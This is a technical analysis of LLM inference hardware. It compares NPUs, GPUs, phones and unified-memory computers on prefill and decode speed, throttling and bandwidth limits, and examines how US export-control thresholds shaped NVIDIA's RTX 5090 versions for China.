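NPUs don't always use less energy than CPUs, despite their reputation for saving it. On a OnePlus 15, GENIE on the NPU used 5.6 millijoules per prompt token, compared with 15 for llama.cpp on the CPU. In decode, however, the NPU used 320 millijoules per token, compared with 97 for the CPU.

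### Four processors with similar bandwidth

An NPU could decode faster than a GPU simply because it has faster memory. *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (Prieto and Abad, 2025) controlled for this by comparing an NPU and a GPU with the same memory bandwidth, 102 GB/s.

The GPU was in a Jetson Orin Nano Super, which Bi and colleagues also tested. RaiderChip, a Spanish startup, designed the NPU, which ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a developer can reconfigure. Prieto and Abad also tested the Jetson's ARM CPU and an Intel desktop CPU. They ran 11 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, at 16 bits and in a 4-bit format, and averaged ten runs of 1,024 tokens each. Some of the larger models did not fit in the Jetson's 8 GB of memory.

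The speeds in the table are tokens per second relative to the Jetson's GPU. The last two columns are calculated from the other three and are approximate.

| Processor | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Power (W) | Speed | Speed per GB/s | Tokens per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel i5-12400 CPU | 76.7 | 75 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Jetson ARM CPU | 102 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Jetson GPU | 102 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
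| RaiderChip NPU, 16-bit weights | 102 | 24 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| RaiderChip NPU, 4-bit weights | 102 | 24 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

Dividing by bandwidth helps the Intel CPU, which has the slowest memory, but doesn't change the ranking of the other three. The NPU's lead over the GPU varied between models. Design & Reuse's *RaiderChip NPU leads edge LLM benchmarks against GPUs and CPUs* (2025), a press release that promotes the NPU, gives maximum leads of 93% at 16 bits and 110% at 4 bits.

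Neither processor can read faster than 102 GB/s, so if both read the same number of bytes per token, the NPU's 1.7-fold lead means that the GPU used at most 59% of its specified bandwidth. The NPU was faster despite having lower arithmetic throughput. Its 2,232 multiplier blocks run at 250 MHz, which gives about 1.1 TOPS if each block does one multiply-accumulate per cycle. This estimate is rough, but it is far below the 9.6 TFLOP/s that Bi and colleagues measured on the same model of Jetson.

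The systems had equal bandwidth but differed in other ways. The CPUs and GPU ran llama.cpp, while the NPU used RaiderChip's own software and file format, so the bytes read per token may have differed. The NPU also used a different type of memory, and running it on an FPGA raised its power draw. The test therefore compares complete systems, and its result doesn't apply to phone NPUs, for which Cai and colleagues found the opposite ranking in decode.

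### What heat does to a sustained run

Cai and colleagues cooled their phones before each test and saw no throttling, the automatic slowdown of a chip that is getting too hot. Most phones have no fan, so they can't run at top speed for long.

Tummalapalli and colleagues ran a 4-bit Qwen2.5-1.5B on an iPhone 16 Pro, generating the same 819-token essay 20 times with one-second pauses over about 11 minutes. The phone peaked at 40.5 tokens per second in the first two runs, slowed sharply by the third and averaged 23.7 over the last four, a drop of 41.5%. A Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra slowed by 15%, from 12.2 tokens per second to a plateau of 10.4, in a session of about 50 minutes. However, the Samsung's screen was off, and its software processed prompts in small pieces to limit heat, so a 258-token prompt took 91 seconds.

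Other tests also found large drops in speed. *HybridInfer* (2026) reports 14 to 24 tokens per second for Llama 3.2 3B on a cool phone and 4 to 13 under sustained load. In *Millie 2* (2026), an iPhone 18 Pro ran a compressed 177-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model for an hour without a fan and averaged 8.1 tokens per second, less than half of the 16.9 in its fastest short test. Heat may not explain the whole gap, because the model did not fit in the phone's memory, so the phone had to fetch weights from storage.

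Throttling can affect prefill and decode differently. *ThermE* (2026) ran Qwen3-8B for 150 minutes on a small device at 48 °C. After 45 minutes, the wait for the first token was 2.43 times as long as normal, but the time per output token was only 1.11 times as long. This makes sense if throttling lowers the processor's clock rate but leaves the memory speed mostly unchanged. On the iPhone 16 Pro, decode slowed almost as much as prefill, so the phone's memory may also have slowed, or its GPU may have become too slow to use the available bandwidth.

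*Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) tracked throttling for longer, though during training rather than inference. An iPhone 17 Pro started at 166 tokens per second and settled at 83 to 89, with half of the loss in the first six minutes. Scheduled pauses didn't help, because they took more time than the cooler phone saved. The paper argues that inference seldom causes throttling, since a request takes seconds and the phone cools between requests. That is probably true of short questions, but the iPhone 16 Pro slowed down after less than a minute of generating text, so a reasoning model or an agent could easily run long enough to cause throttling.

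### Estimating compute from the rating and the time

The iPhone 16 Pro generated 16,380 tokens in about 644 seconds of decode. Applying the speed of its fastest answer to the whole period would give 26,000 tokens, making both the token count and the compute estimate 59% too high.

An estimate based on the TOPS rating would be much further off. Tummalapalli and colleagues list the phone's Neural Engine at about 35 TOPS. At that rate, it could perform 23,000 trillion operations over the whole session, including prefill, but the model needed only about 65 trillion, roughly 1/350 of that number. The model also ran on the phone's GPU, which the rating doesn't cover.

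A utilisation figure could correct for this only if it came from a run of similar length on the same processor, with the same software and at a similar temperature. Throttling doesn't affect an estimate based on a token count.

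## Computers whose processors share one memory

The CPU, GPU and neural processor in a phone all read from the same memory chips. Apple's Macs, NVIDIA's DGX Spark and PCs with AMD's Ryzen AI Max use this design, called unified memory, on a larger scale. A PC with a separate graphics card has ordinary system memory for the CPU and a smaller, much faster memory on the card. Data has to move between the two over a slower connection called PCIe. *Native LLM and MLLM Inference at Scale on Apple Silicon* (2026) explains that with unified memory, every processor can use the same copy of the weights.

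Unified memory is larger than a graphics card's memory but slower. *Local Inference*, a guide from the model-hosting company Baseten, compares the RTX 5090 with Apple's M3 Ultra, which has 16 times the memory and less than half the bandwidth. The table also includes newer Apple chips, with figures from Apple (2026), and three other machines, with figures from Tom's Hardware's *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio* (2026). The last column is each bandwidth divided by 38 GB, the approximate size of a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits.

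| Machine or chip | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Decode limit for the 70B model (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 1,792 | does not fit |
| Apple M5 Ultra | up to 512 | 1,200 | 32 |
| Apple M3 Ultra | up to 512 | 819 | 22 |
| Apple M5 Max | up to 128 | 614 | 16 |
| Apple M4 Max | up to 128 | 546 | 14 |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | 128 | 273 | 7 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 128 | 256 | 7 |

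Peak compute is harder to compare. Tom's Hardware gives 30 TFLOP/s for the DGX Spark and 14.8 for the AMD chip, both at 32 bits and without matrix units. It gives no figure for the M4 Max, because Apple doesn't publish the clock speed needed to calculate one. When Tom's Hardware tested two large models, the DGX Spark processed prompts fastest and the M4 Max generated text fastest.

Comparing two Apple chips separates the effects of compute and bandwidth more clearly. The M5 has 28% more memory bandwidth than the M4 and new matrix units in its GPU. In Apple's tests of six models on both chips, the M5 generated text 19% to 27% faster but produced the first token 3.3 to 4.1 times as fast.

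### Seventy billion parameters at 4 bits

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) uses the 38 GB model as its main example. A computer that reads 400 GB/s takes 95 milliseconds to read the weights once, so it can generate 10 to 11 tokens per second. However, the paper's energy table lists 32 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model on an M4 Max. Plain decoding at that speed would need about 1,200 GB/s, more than twice the chip's bandwidth, so the energy figure in that row is too low.

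Their operation count is further off. They estimate that a single query takes 10 to 100 billion FLOP, but this model needs 140 billion to process one token. Their energy estimates assume a query with 1,000 prompt tokens and 500 output tokens, which would take 210 trillion FLOP, at least 2,000 times their estimate.

Measured speeds are below the limits in the table. Javat and Kazakov ran Llama 3.3 70B at 4 bits and got 13.1 tokens per second on an M3 Ultra, roughly 60% of what its bandwidth allows. On an M4 Pro, which has 273 GB/s of bandwidth, they got 5.1 tokens per second, roughly 70% of what that allows. HotHardware's *Ryzen AI Halo Review* reports six to seven tokens per second for Llama 3.1 70B on small desktop computers, even with a 3-bit format.

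### When a model spills out of the graphics card

A 38 GB model does not fit on a 24 GB or 32 GB card. The usual remedy is to keep some of the layers in system memory and have the CPU compute them. The layers run one after another, so the GPU waits while the CPU works, and the two reading times add up:

time per token ≈ (bytes on the card ÷ card bandwidth) + (bytes in system memory ÷ system bandwidth)

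Suppose an RTX 5090 holds 28 GB of the weights and uses its remaining 4 GB for the KV cache and working memory. The other 10 GB of weights are in a desktop PC's system memory, which has a bandwidth of 76.7 GB/s, the same as the Intel machine that Prieto and Abad tested. For each token, the card takes 16 milliseconds to read its share and the CPU then takes 130, so the PC generates 6.8 tokens per second. A card with the same bandwidth and enough memory for the whole model would generate 47.

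The weights in system memory, about a quarter of the total, therefore take 89% of the time. With more than about 6 GB of the weights in system memory, this PC is slower than a unified-memory computer with 400 GB/s, although its graphics card has more than four times that bandwidth. A 24 GB RTX 4090 with 20 GB of the weights on the card would generate about four tokens per second.

The only available measurement is slower than the formula predicts. Javat and Kazakov put a quarter of Llama 3.3 70B on the CPU of an RTX 5090 system and got 2.3 tokens per second, or 435 milliseconds per token. They used Q4_K_M, which takes about 43 GB at this model size, so the CPU held nearly 11 GB and processed it at only about 26 GB/s. A slow CPU routine or slow system memory seems a likelier cause than PCIe, which Javat and Kazakov blame and which carries 32 to 64 GB/s. They also say that the CPU computes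 the layers it holds, in which case only the activations, a few tens of kilobytes, have to cross PCIe for each token, not the weights.

Spilling also invalidates a roofline drawn for the card alone. On NVIDIA devices, Bi and colleagues measured only the bandwidth of the card's own memory, which is the right figure as long as everything fits there. In the worked example, the GPU does about three quarters of the arithmetic but is active only 11% of the time. The operation count per token is still 140 billion.

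A long text, like a large model, can exceed a graphics card's memory. Hardware Corner's *Apple M5 Max for Local LLMs* (2026) reports that an NVIDIA card processed prompts almost four times as fast as the M5 Max and generated text two to three times as fast. However, the RTX 5090 could not load a 64,000-token context that the M5 Max handled. Unified memory can also run out. HotHardware gave Llama 3.1 70B a 64,000-token prompt on a Mac with 64 GB of memory. The cache alone would need about 21 GB, the Mac began using its storage drive as extra memory, and no answer started within the five-minute limit.

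### Mixture-of-experts models

A large unified memory suits mixture-of-experts models. In each layer of such a model, a small router selects a few of the many sub-networks, called experts, for each token. The next token may use different experts, so the computer normally keeps them all in memory. The parameters a token uses, called its active parameters, determine how much arithmetic the token requires.

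The names of mixture-of-experts models often include both the total and active parameter counts. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. The memory figures below come from Apple's comparison of the M4 and M5, and the FLOP figures come from the two-FLOP rule.

| Model | Weight format | Memory in use (GB) | FLOP per token (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
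| Qwen3-8B | 16-bit | 17.5 | 16 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4-bit | 17.3 | 6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4-bit | 9.2 | 28 |

The first two models use nearly the same amount of memory, but one needs 2.7 times as many operations per token as the other. Qwen3-14B needs the most operations and uses the least memory. Ranking the three models by memory use would therefore give the wrong order for operations per token.

Generation speed can also mislead about how much arithmetic a chip is doing. On the M4 Pro, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B generated 52.3 tokens per second and Llama 3.3 70B generated 5.1, although Qwen is the larger model. At 6 billion FLOP per token, Qwen's speed comes to 0.31 TFLOP/s. Llama's comes to 0.71 TFLOP/s, more than twice as much arithmetic per second.

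Bandwidth predicts the speed of these models less accurately than that of ordinary (dense) models. The M4 Max has twice the bandwidth of the DGX Spark. Tom's Hardware found that the M4 Max was 1.8 times as fast as the Spark at decoding the dense Gemma 4 12B, but only 1.5 times as fast for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with about 5 billion active parameters, and 1.25 times as fast for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 3 billion. When there are fewer weights to read, the fixed time per token makes up a larger share of the total.

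Quantisation gives a smaller speedup for the same reason. In *Evaluating the Applicability of LLM Inference Optimizations on Apple Silicon*, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, which has about a billion active parameters, ran on an M3 Ultra at 141 tokens per second in 16 bits and 221 in Q4_K_M. That is 1.6 times as fast, compared with about 2.5 times for the dense Llama 3.1 8B in llama.cpp's table.

Software can outweigh bandwidth altogether. Users of oMLX, an inference program for Macs, publish their results, and oMLX's *gpt-oss-120b-MXFP4-Q8* gives these for the M5 Max and, on a separate page, the M3 Ultra:

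| Chip | Prefill, 1,000 / 4,000 tokens (tokens/s) | Decode, 1,000 / 4,000 tokens of context (tokens/s) | Decode speedup, 2 / 4 sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5 Max | 952 / 1,618 | 84.7 / 80.1 | 1.41 / 1.82 |
| M3 Ultra | 584 / 703 | 65.4 / 67.6 | 1.66 / 2.22 |

The M5 Max decoded faster despite having a quarter less bandwidth. It also ran a newer version of oMLX, so the table doesn't prove that the chip itself runs this model better.

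The last column shows how weakly batching works here. The sequences share fewer weight reads than in a dense model, because each picks its own experts. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts and uses four per token. If the router chose evenly and independently for each sequence, the average number read per layer would be:

experts read = 128 × (1 − (1 − 4/128)^batch size)

That gives 4 experts for one sequence, 7.9 for two, 15.3 for four and 82 for 32. A pass for four sequences reads 3.8 times as many experts as a pass for one, but on the M5 Max it took only 2.2 times as long, because the sequences share the attention weights and the output layer, and some of the time is fixed. Operations per token don't depend on the batch size, but bytes read per token do, so the crossover formula for dense models gives too small a batch.

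During prefill, a 1,024-token prompt sends each expert of gpt-oss-120b only about 32 tokens on average, which may be too few to use the matrix units fully. This is probably one reason the M5 Max's prefill was 70% faster with a longer prompt of 4,000 tokens.

The newest results, from November 2026, are for the M5 Ultra. RigBase's *Apple M5 Ultra 64-core 256GB (oMLX oQ6e + MTP)* (2026) lists about 4,100 tokens per second in prefill and 96.5 in decode for a 6-bit Qwen3.8 Flash-Next with 128,000 tokens of context. A second RigBase entry lists about 2,000 in prefill and 28 to 114 in decode for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Users reported these figures. Both runs used multi-token prediction, a form of speculative decoding in which the model drafts its own next tokens, so operations per second can't be calculated from output speed alone. The DeepSeek run kept one of the model's lookup tables on the storage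 drive, so its peak memory use of 194 GB leaves out part of the model.

### One request on two machines

Because prefill needs arithmetic and decode needs bandwidth, two computers with opposite strengths can divide a request between them. The programmer Simon Willison, in *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference*, describes an experiment by EXO Labs, which makes software for linking computers. A DGX Spark with 100 TFLOP/s processed an 8,192-token prompt for Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits and sent the KV cache over a network cable to an M3 Ultra Mac Studio, which generated the answer. The Mac has only 26 TFLOP/s but three times the Spark's bandwidth. The pair achieved a 2.8-fold speedup.

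The hardware limits explain most of this:

| Machine | Prefill of 8,192 tokens (s) | Decode, per token (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | 1.3 | 63 |
| M3 Ultra | 5.0 | 21 |

The cache is about 1.1 GB, which takes 0.9 seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second. The Spark can send each layer's part while it computes the next layer, so most of the transfer need not add to the wait. If the transfer adds no time, the pair is 2.8 times as fast as the Mac alone for an answer of 35 tokens, but only 1.3 times as fast for one of 500 tokens. Splitting the work this way is mainly useful for long prompts with short answers.

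Machines can also share the decoding. In tensor parallelism, each machine holds a slice of every weight matrix and all of them read at once, so their bandwidths add up. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a run of whole layers and they take turns, so for a single request their times add up, as they do when a model doesn't fit in a graphics card's memory. *SiliconBench* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on pairs of Macs. Tensor parallelism over a fast direct link raised speed, while pipeline parallelism over an ordinary network connection lowered it. Because the links also differed, the test can't separate the effect of the method from that of the link. Apple advertises that a cluster of four Mac Studios reaches up to three times the speed of one.

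### Two processors on one chip

Processors that share one memory also share its bandwidth, so using them together doesn't add bandwidth. *FusionML* (2026) found that using the CPU and GPU of Apple chips together helps prefill but not decode. *EdgeAgent* (2026) timed single matrix multiplications on an M4. With a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the CPU and GPU together were 1.36 times as fast as the GPU alone. With a 4,096 by 128,256 matrix, the size of Llama 3 8B's output layer, they were 0.99 times as fast, because both were limited by the same memory bandwidth.

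On a phone chip, by contrast, two processors together used more memory bandwidth than one. *Characterizing Mobile SoC for Accelerating Heterogeneous LLM Inference* (2025) measured Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, which has a specified bandwidth of 68 GB/s. During decode, the CPU, GPU and NPU each reached only 40 to 45 GB/s alone, but the GPU and NPU together reached about 60 GB/s. A second processor can therefore speed up decode if the first leaves bandwidth unused, but the M4's GPU evidently left very little.

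### What to enter in a hardware-based estimate

Estimating compute from peak throughput, time and utilisation requires a single peak, but a shared-memory computer has several. In *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, Geerling measured 1.3 TFLOP/s for the M3 Ultra with HPL, the 64-bit benchmark used to rank supercomputers. EXO's figure for the same chip is 26 TFLOP/s, 20 times as high. Both are correct, but only EXO's is relevant to language models, because they rarely use 64-bit arithmetic. Cai and colleagues found that the peaks of a phone's CPU, GPU and NPU also differ widely.

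Adding the peaks assumes that all the processors work at full speed at the same time, but in EXO's experiment the two machines mostly took turns. With the 35-token answer, the request needs about 132 trillion operations and takes 2.0 seconds at the ideal speeds. The average throughput is 51% of the two machines' combined peak, 65% of the DGX Spark's and about 250% of the Mac's. Someone who knew only that the answer came from the Mac would count less than half of the operations, even if they assumed that it ran at its peak throughout.

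The estimate must count memory bandwidth once for the whole chip, however many processors take part, and other programs use that bandwidth too. *EdgePace* (2026) points out that a language model on the GPU and an unrelated task on the CPU slow each other down even though they use different areas of memory. A counter of total memory traffic would include traffic from both, and the CPU task would lower the model's tokens per second without changing the operations per token.

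Memory use is no easier to assign to a particular processor. Zhang and colleagues note that on a Mac, the weights and caches share one pool of memory with the operating system, the browser and everything else. Since any processor can read the same copy of the weights, the total memory in use doesn't show which one did the arithmetic. It doesn't show the model's size either. Apple's MLX library may keep memory for reuse after the model has finished with it. Several inference programs let the user set a memory limit, but two of the nine that the study tested filled nearly all of the machine's memory despite explicit limits, and slowed down as they did so.

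One of the study's tests ran three prompts of 30,000, 5,000 and 10 tokens. When the program mlx_lm ran them together, it padded all of them to the length of the longest, so it processed 90,000 positions for 35,010 real tokens. On a Mac with 64 GB of memory, this took almost no longer than running the prompts one after another. On a Mac with 32 GB, the operating system began compressing the caches and had to decompress them for every new token, which made the run 2.5 times as long. The program gave no error message, and anyone estimating compute from running time would have counted the delay as extra arithmetic.

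## The RTX 5090 and its two versions for China

NVIDIA has sold one graphics chip as three cards, so buyers can see the separate effects of changing compute and bandwidth. The RTX 5090 came out in January 2025 alongside the RTX 5090D, a version for China with slower matrix arithmetic. The RTX 5090D V2 followed in August 2025, with the same slower arithmetic and a smaller, slower memory. All three have 680 tensor cores, a boost clock of 2,407 MHz and a power limit of 575 watts.

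| | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090D | RTX 5090D V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI TOPS (4-bit, sparse) | 3,352 | 2,375 | 2,375 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,792 | 1,792 | 1,344 |
| Memory (GB) | 32 | 32 | 24 |
| Launch price | $1,999 | $2,299 | $2,299 |

These specifications come from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more*, which attributes both cuts to US export controls. A published rule contains a threshold that fits the first cut, but the threshold for the second comes only from press reports.

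### How the 2023 rule rates a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, rates chips by total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second, so 2 × MacTOPS is the ordinary TOPS figure on a data sheet. The bit length is that of the larger input to the multiplication, so a chip that multiplies 4-bit weights by 16-bit activations is doing 16-bit operations, regardless of the model file's size. The exporter adds up the performance of all the processing units on the chip, using the rate for dense matrices, and takes the highest result if different number formats give different results.

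The RTX 3090 shows why the last step matters. Its peak 16-bit throughput gives 1,136 with 32-bit running totals and 2,272 with 16-bit ones. Its peak 4-bit throughput also gives 2,272, so the card's TPP is 2,272.

NVIDIA's AI TOPS figures for the RTX 50 series assume sparse matrices, so they have to be halved first:

RTX 5090: 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704

RTX 5090D and 5090D V2: 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750

The rule's main threshold is 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 TOPS at 8 bits or 300 TFLOP/s at 16 bits. The RTX 5090 is well above it, and the two versions for China are 1% below it.

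If the 5090D were a data-centre chip, it would need a licence even with a TPP of 4,750. Data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 also need one if their performance density, the TPP per square millimetre of logic chip, is at least 5.92. The 5090D's chip measures 750 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.3. The card is exempt because its TPP is below 4,800 and its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, officials check for features such as a high-bandwidth connection socket and consider how the company advertises the chip.

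Under the 2023 rule, even a gaming card above 4,800 does not need a regular licence, because it qualifies for an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. For China, CSET describes this as an expedited licence that the exporter must request at least 25 days before shipping, and gives the RTX 4090 as an example. Notebookcheck says a ban blocked that card. This is stronger than the rule's wording, although CSET adds that nobody outside the agency knew what standard it would apply to these requests.

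The rule let NVIDIA sell a card scoring below 4,800 in China without an application, but it did not require the company to make a slower card. A card stays under that threshold if its AI TOPS rating is below 2,400. NVIDIA chose 2,375, so the press account of its motive is very likely right.

### What each cut does to the ceilings

The table below applies the roofline model to an 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights, assuming the card also multiplies at 4 bits. The crossover is the number of sequences or prompt tokens at which arithmetic, rather than reading the weights, starts to limit speed. The last row assumes the Q4_K_M format and leaves 4 GB free for the KV cache and working memory.

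| | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090D | RTX 5090D V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 4-bit peak (TOPS) | 1,676 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| Prefill ceiling (tokens/s) | 105,000 | 74,000 | 74,000 |
| Decode ceiling, one sequence (tokens/s) | 448 | 448 | 336 |
| Ridge point (operations per byte) | 935 | 663 | 884 |
| Crossover | 234 | 166 | 221 |
| Largest model that fits (billion parameters) | 46 | 46 | 33 |

The first cut, to peak compute, lowers the prefill ceiling by 29% but doesn't affect single-user decode. Generating 448 tokens per second takes about 7 trillion operations per second, which is 0.4% of the RTX 5090's peak and 0.6% of the 5090D's. Even if NVIDIA had cut the peak by 99%, arithmetic would not have become the limit in this calculation. The second cut, to memory bandwidth, lowers the decode ceiling by 25% without changing the prefill ceiling.

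The 5090D V2 has 71% of the RTX 5090's compute and 75% of its bandwidth, so its ratio of compute to bandwidth is nearly the same and it behaves like a smaller RTX 5090. The 5090D, by contrast, has unusually high bandwidth for its rated compute.

Losing memory capacity can reduce decoding speed far more than losing bandwidth. A 40-billion-parameter model in Q4_K_M takes up about 24.4 GB. The first two cards could hold it and decode up to 73 tokens per second. On the V2, 4.4 GB of the model would spill into system memory, which would lower the limit to 14 tokens per second at the desktop memory speed of 76.7 GB/s used earlier.

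The size of the first cut is less certain at other precisions because the published specifications list only one AI figure for each card. If the RTX 5090's 16-bit peak halves when it keeps running totals in 32 bits, as the RTX 3090's does, its TPP in that mode is 3,352. That is already below 4,800, so NVIDIA would have had no regulatory reason to slow that mode down.

### Measured speeds

Few tests compare the three cards directly, and the best available one covers only the two Chinese versions. Khan's *China-Exclusive RTX 5090 D V2 Benchmarks Reveal 2% Slower Gaming Performance* reports results from the Chinese site Expreview. The V2 was 2% slower than the 5090D in games, up to 25% slower in productivity software and 10% slower in AI tests. If a program is limited by bandwidth part of the time and by arithmetic the rest, a 10% loss of speed means that bandwidth was the limit for about a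 third of the time. That share would be low for single-user decode, but the AI tests may have included image generation or other work that depends more on arithmetic, so the 10% is weak evidence about language models.

Javat and Kazakov's ordinary RTX 5090 decoded Qwen3-8B at 92 tokens per second with 16-bit weights. Each token requires reading about 15.1 GB, so the card read about 1,390 GB/s, or 78% of its specified bandwidth. The V2's full bandwidth is only 1,344 GB/s, so it could not match this speed. If it also reached 78% of its specified bandwidth, it would decode 69 tokens per second. The RTX 5090 performed only 1.4 TFLOP/s of arithmetic, so the 5090D should be as fast in this test.

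The fastest prefill result is 5,547 tokens per second, which AI-Radar reported for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model using native 4-bit arithmetic. That is about 300 trillion operations per second, or 18% of the RTX 5090's dense 4-bit peak and 25% of the 5090D's. Knoop and Holtmann's run with 128 short requests used roughly 200 trillion operations per second, counting the prompts and assuming full-length answers. Both workloads would stay well below the 5090D's lower peak.

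Whether the 5090D runs these programs more slowly depends on how NVIDIA imposed the limit. If every matrix instruction takes longer, the parts of a pass that use the matrix units could take up to 41% longer. If the limit takes effect only when throughput gets close to it, these programs would run at the same speed on both cards. A benchmark of prefill on the two cards would show which is true. Until someone publishes one, the 29% describes only the reduction in maximum throughput.

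### How bandwidth entered the rules

The original October 2022 controls included a limit on interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data with each other. NVIDIA designed chips for China that stayed below that limit. According to CSET, the Bureau of Industry and Security believed that such chips could be nearly as good for training as the restricted ones, so the 2023 rule dropped the interconnect limit and relied on TPP, performance density and the data-centre test. None of these includes memory bandwidth.

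NVIDIA then made the H20, a data-centre chip for China that complied with the 2023 rule. In April 2025 the government restricted it anyway, by notifying the company directly. According to the company's securities filing, from 9 April NVIDIA needed a licence to export the H20, and any other circuit achieving the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", to China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies with headquarters there. The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

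Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, a republished news report, adds that officials told NVIDIA on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely. It also cites the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which argued that the Chinese company Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model. NVIDIA (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold H20 stock and purchase commitments.

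The filing contains no number for bandwidth. The numbers came from a competitor. investingLive, summarising a Financial Times report, says Intel told Chinese clients that its chips would need a licence if they reached any of these levels:

- 1,400 GB/s of total memory bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s of input and output bandwidth
- 1,700 GB/s for the two combined

The H20 far exceeds these levels, according to the same report. Read literally, NVIDIA's filing requires a licence only for cards that match the H20, so the 5090D might not need one. By Intel's numbers, the 5090D's memory bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s is clearly over the limit. TechPowerUp relayed a May 2025 report that some NVIDIA partners had told suppliers to suspend preparation and delivery of the 5090D, which the report linked to the 1,400 GB/s limit.

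The V2's design fits that limit closely. The RTX 5090 has 16 memory channels, each providing 112 GB/s. Twelve channels give 1,344 GB/s and thirteen would give 1,456 GB/s, so twelve is the most NVIDIA could keep without slowing the memory. Each channel connects to one 2 GB chip, so the capacity also fell to 24 GB, although no reported limit applied to capacity.

The RTX 6000D, a professional card for China, also has a bandwidth just under the 1,400 GB/s limit, at around 1,398 GB/s according to Tom's Hardware. Earlier reports were less consistent. heise online's *Cat and mouse* described a planned Chinese card with 1.7 to 1.8 TB/s, which would have been over the limit. The two finished cards are better evidence than the early rumours, but NVIDIA's reasons are still an inference. The V2 also went on sale after the administration had signalled, in late July, that it might allow H20 sales to China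 (Fortune, 2025).

### The 2026 thresholds and their laboratory tests

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) defines total DRAM bandwidth as the combined rate, in gigabytes per second, at which a chip exchanges data with its main memory chips. The definition covers both the stacked memory inside a data-centre chip's package and the separate GDDR chips on a graphics card. Bandwidth to memory reached over an interconnect counts as either interconnect or DRAM bandwidth, but not both.

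The rule concerns chips that already need a licence. Officials used to review applications to export them to China under a presumption of denial. They now decide case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and the exporter meets further conditions. The rule's examples are two data-centre chips, NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The RTX 5090's TPP is about a third of the limit, and its bandwidth is just over a quarter of the limit.

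These limits serve a different purpose from Intel's 1,400 GB/s. A chip that reached 1,400 GB/s needed a licence, whereas staying below 6,500 GB/s only improves a chip's chance of getting one. The January rule mentions neither the 2025 notice nor its reported numbers.

The exporter must show, among other conditions, that US customers will not wait longer for chips and that the total TPP exported to China is at most half the total that US customers have received of the same product. A laboratory must also check every shipment before it leaves the United States, but it may test a sample of its own choosing. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. It must confirm the TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of any memory inside the chip's package.

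The laboratory has to confirm that these values are "at or below" the ones in the application, but the rule prescribes no method. A speed test alone cannot confirm this, because it gives only a lower bound on what the chip can do. The laboratory would also need to know the chip's design, including the number of arithmetic units, the highest clock rate and any limits that NVIDIA's firmware imposes.

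The RTX 5090D V2 would be easy to check for bandwidth. Tom's Hardware expects its board to have four empty pads where memory chips would otherwise sit, so an inspector could count the twelve chips and multiply. The compute limit would be harder to verify, since the card has the same tensor cores and clock rate as the RTX 5090. (The V2 would not need this test, because it is below the 4,800 line. The example only shows which kind of limit leaves physical evidence.)

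In June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported Bureau guidance that companies headquartered in China still need a licence for controlled chips, wherever the chips are going. Exporters had asked whether the requirement still applied because it had moved into a part of the regulations that the government had stopped enforcing.

The larger change took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends the controls to data centres abroad that rent out computing power to Chinese companies. It also adds a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-owned companies there. The threshold for data centres, counting linked ones together, is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That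 is about 1,790 times the TPP of one RTX 5090.

### Should a chip's rating include bandwidth?

One argument for limiting only peak compute is simplicity. Anyone with a data sheet can calculate TPP, and the Bureau rewrote its 2022 rule partly because companies had found it too complex. Compute is also the right limit for the purpose CSET describes, which was to keep China from training frontier models, because training depends mostly on arithmetic. Processing long prompts and large batches does too.

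Adding a second measure can also weaken a rule, as the interconnect limit did, if a chip escapes control by staying below either limit. Its maker can then cut the less useful specification and keep the other. But if exceeding either limit is enough to bring a chip under control, the second measure covers chips that the first would miss. The January 2026 thresholds work this way, since a chip that exceeds either one still faces the presumption of denial, and so did the levels that Intel reported.

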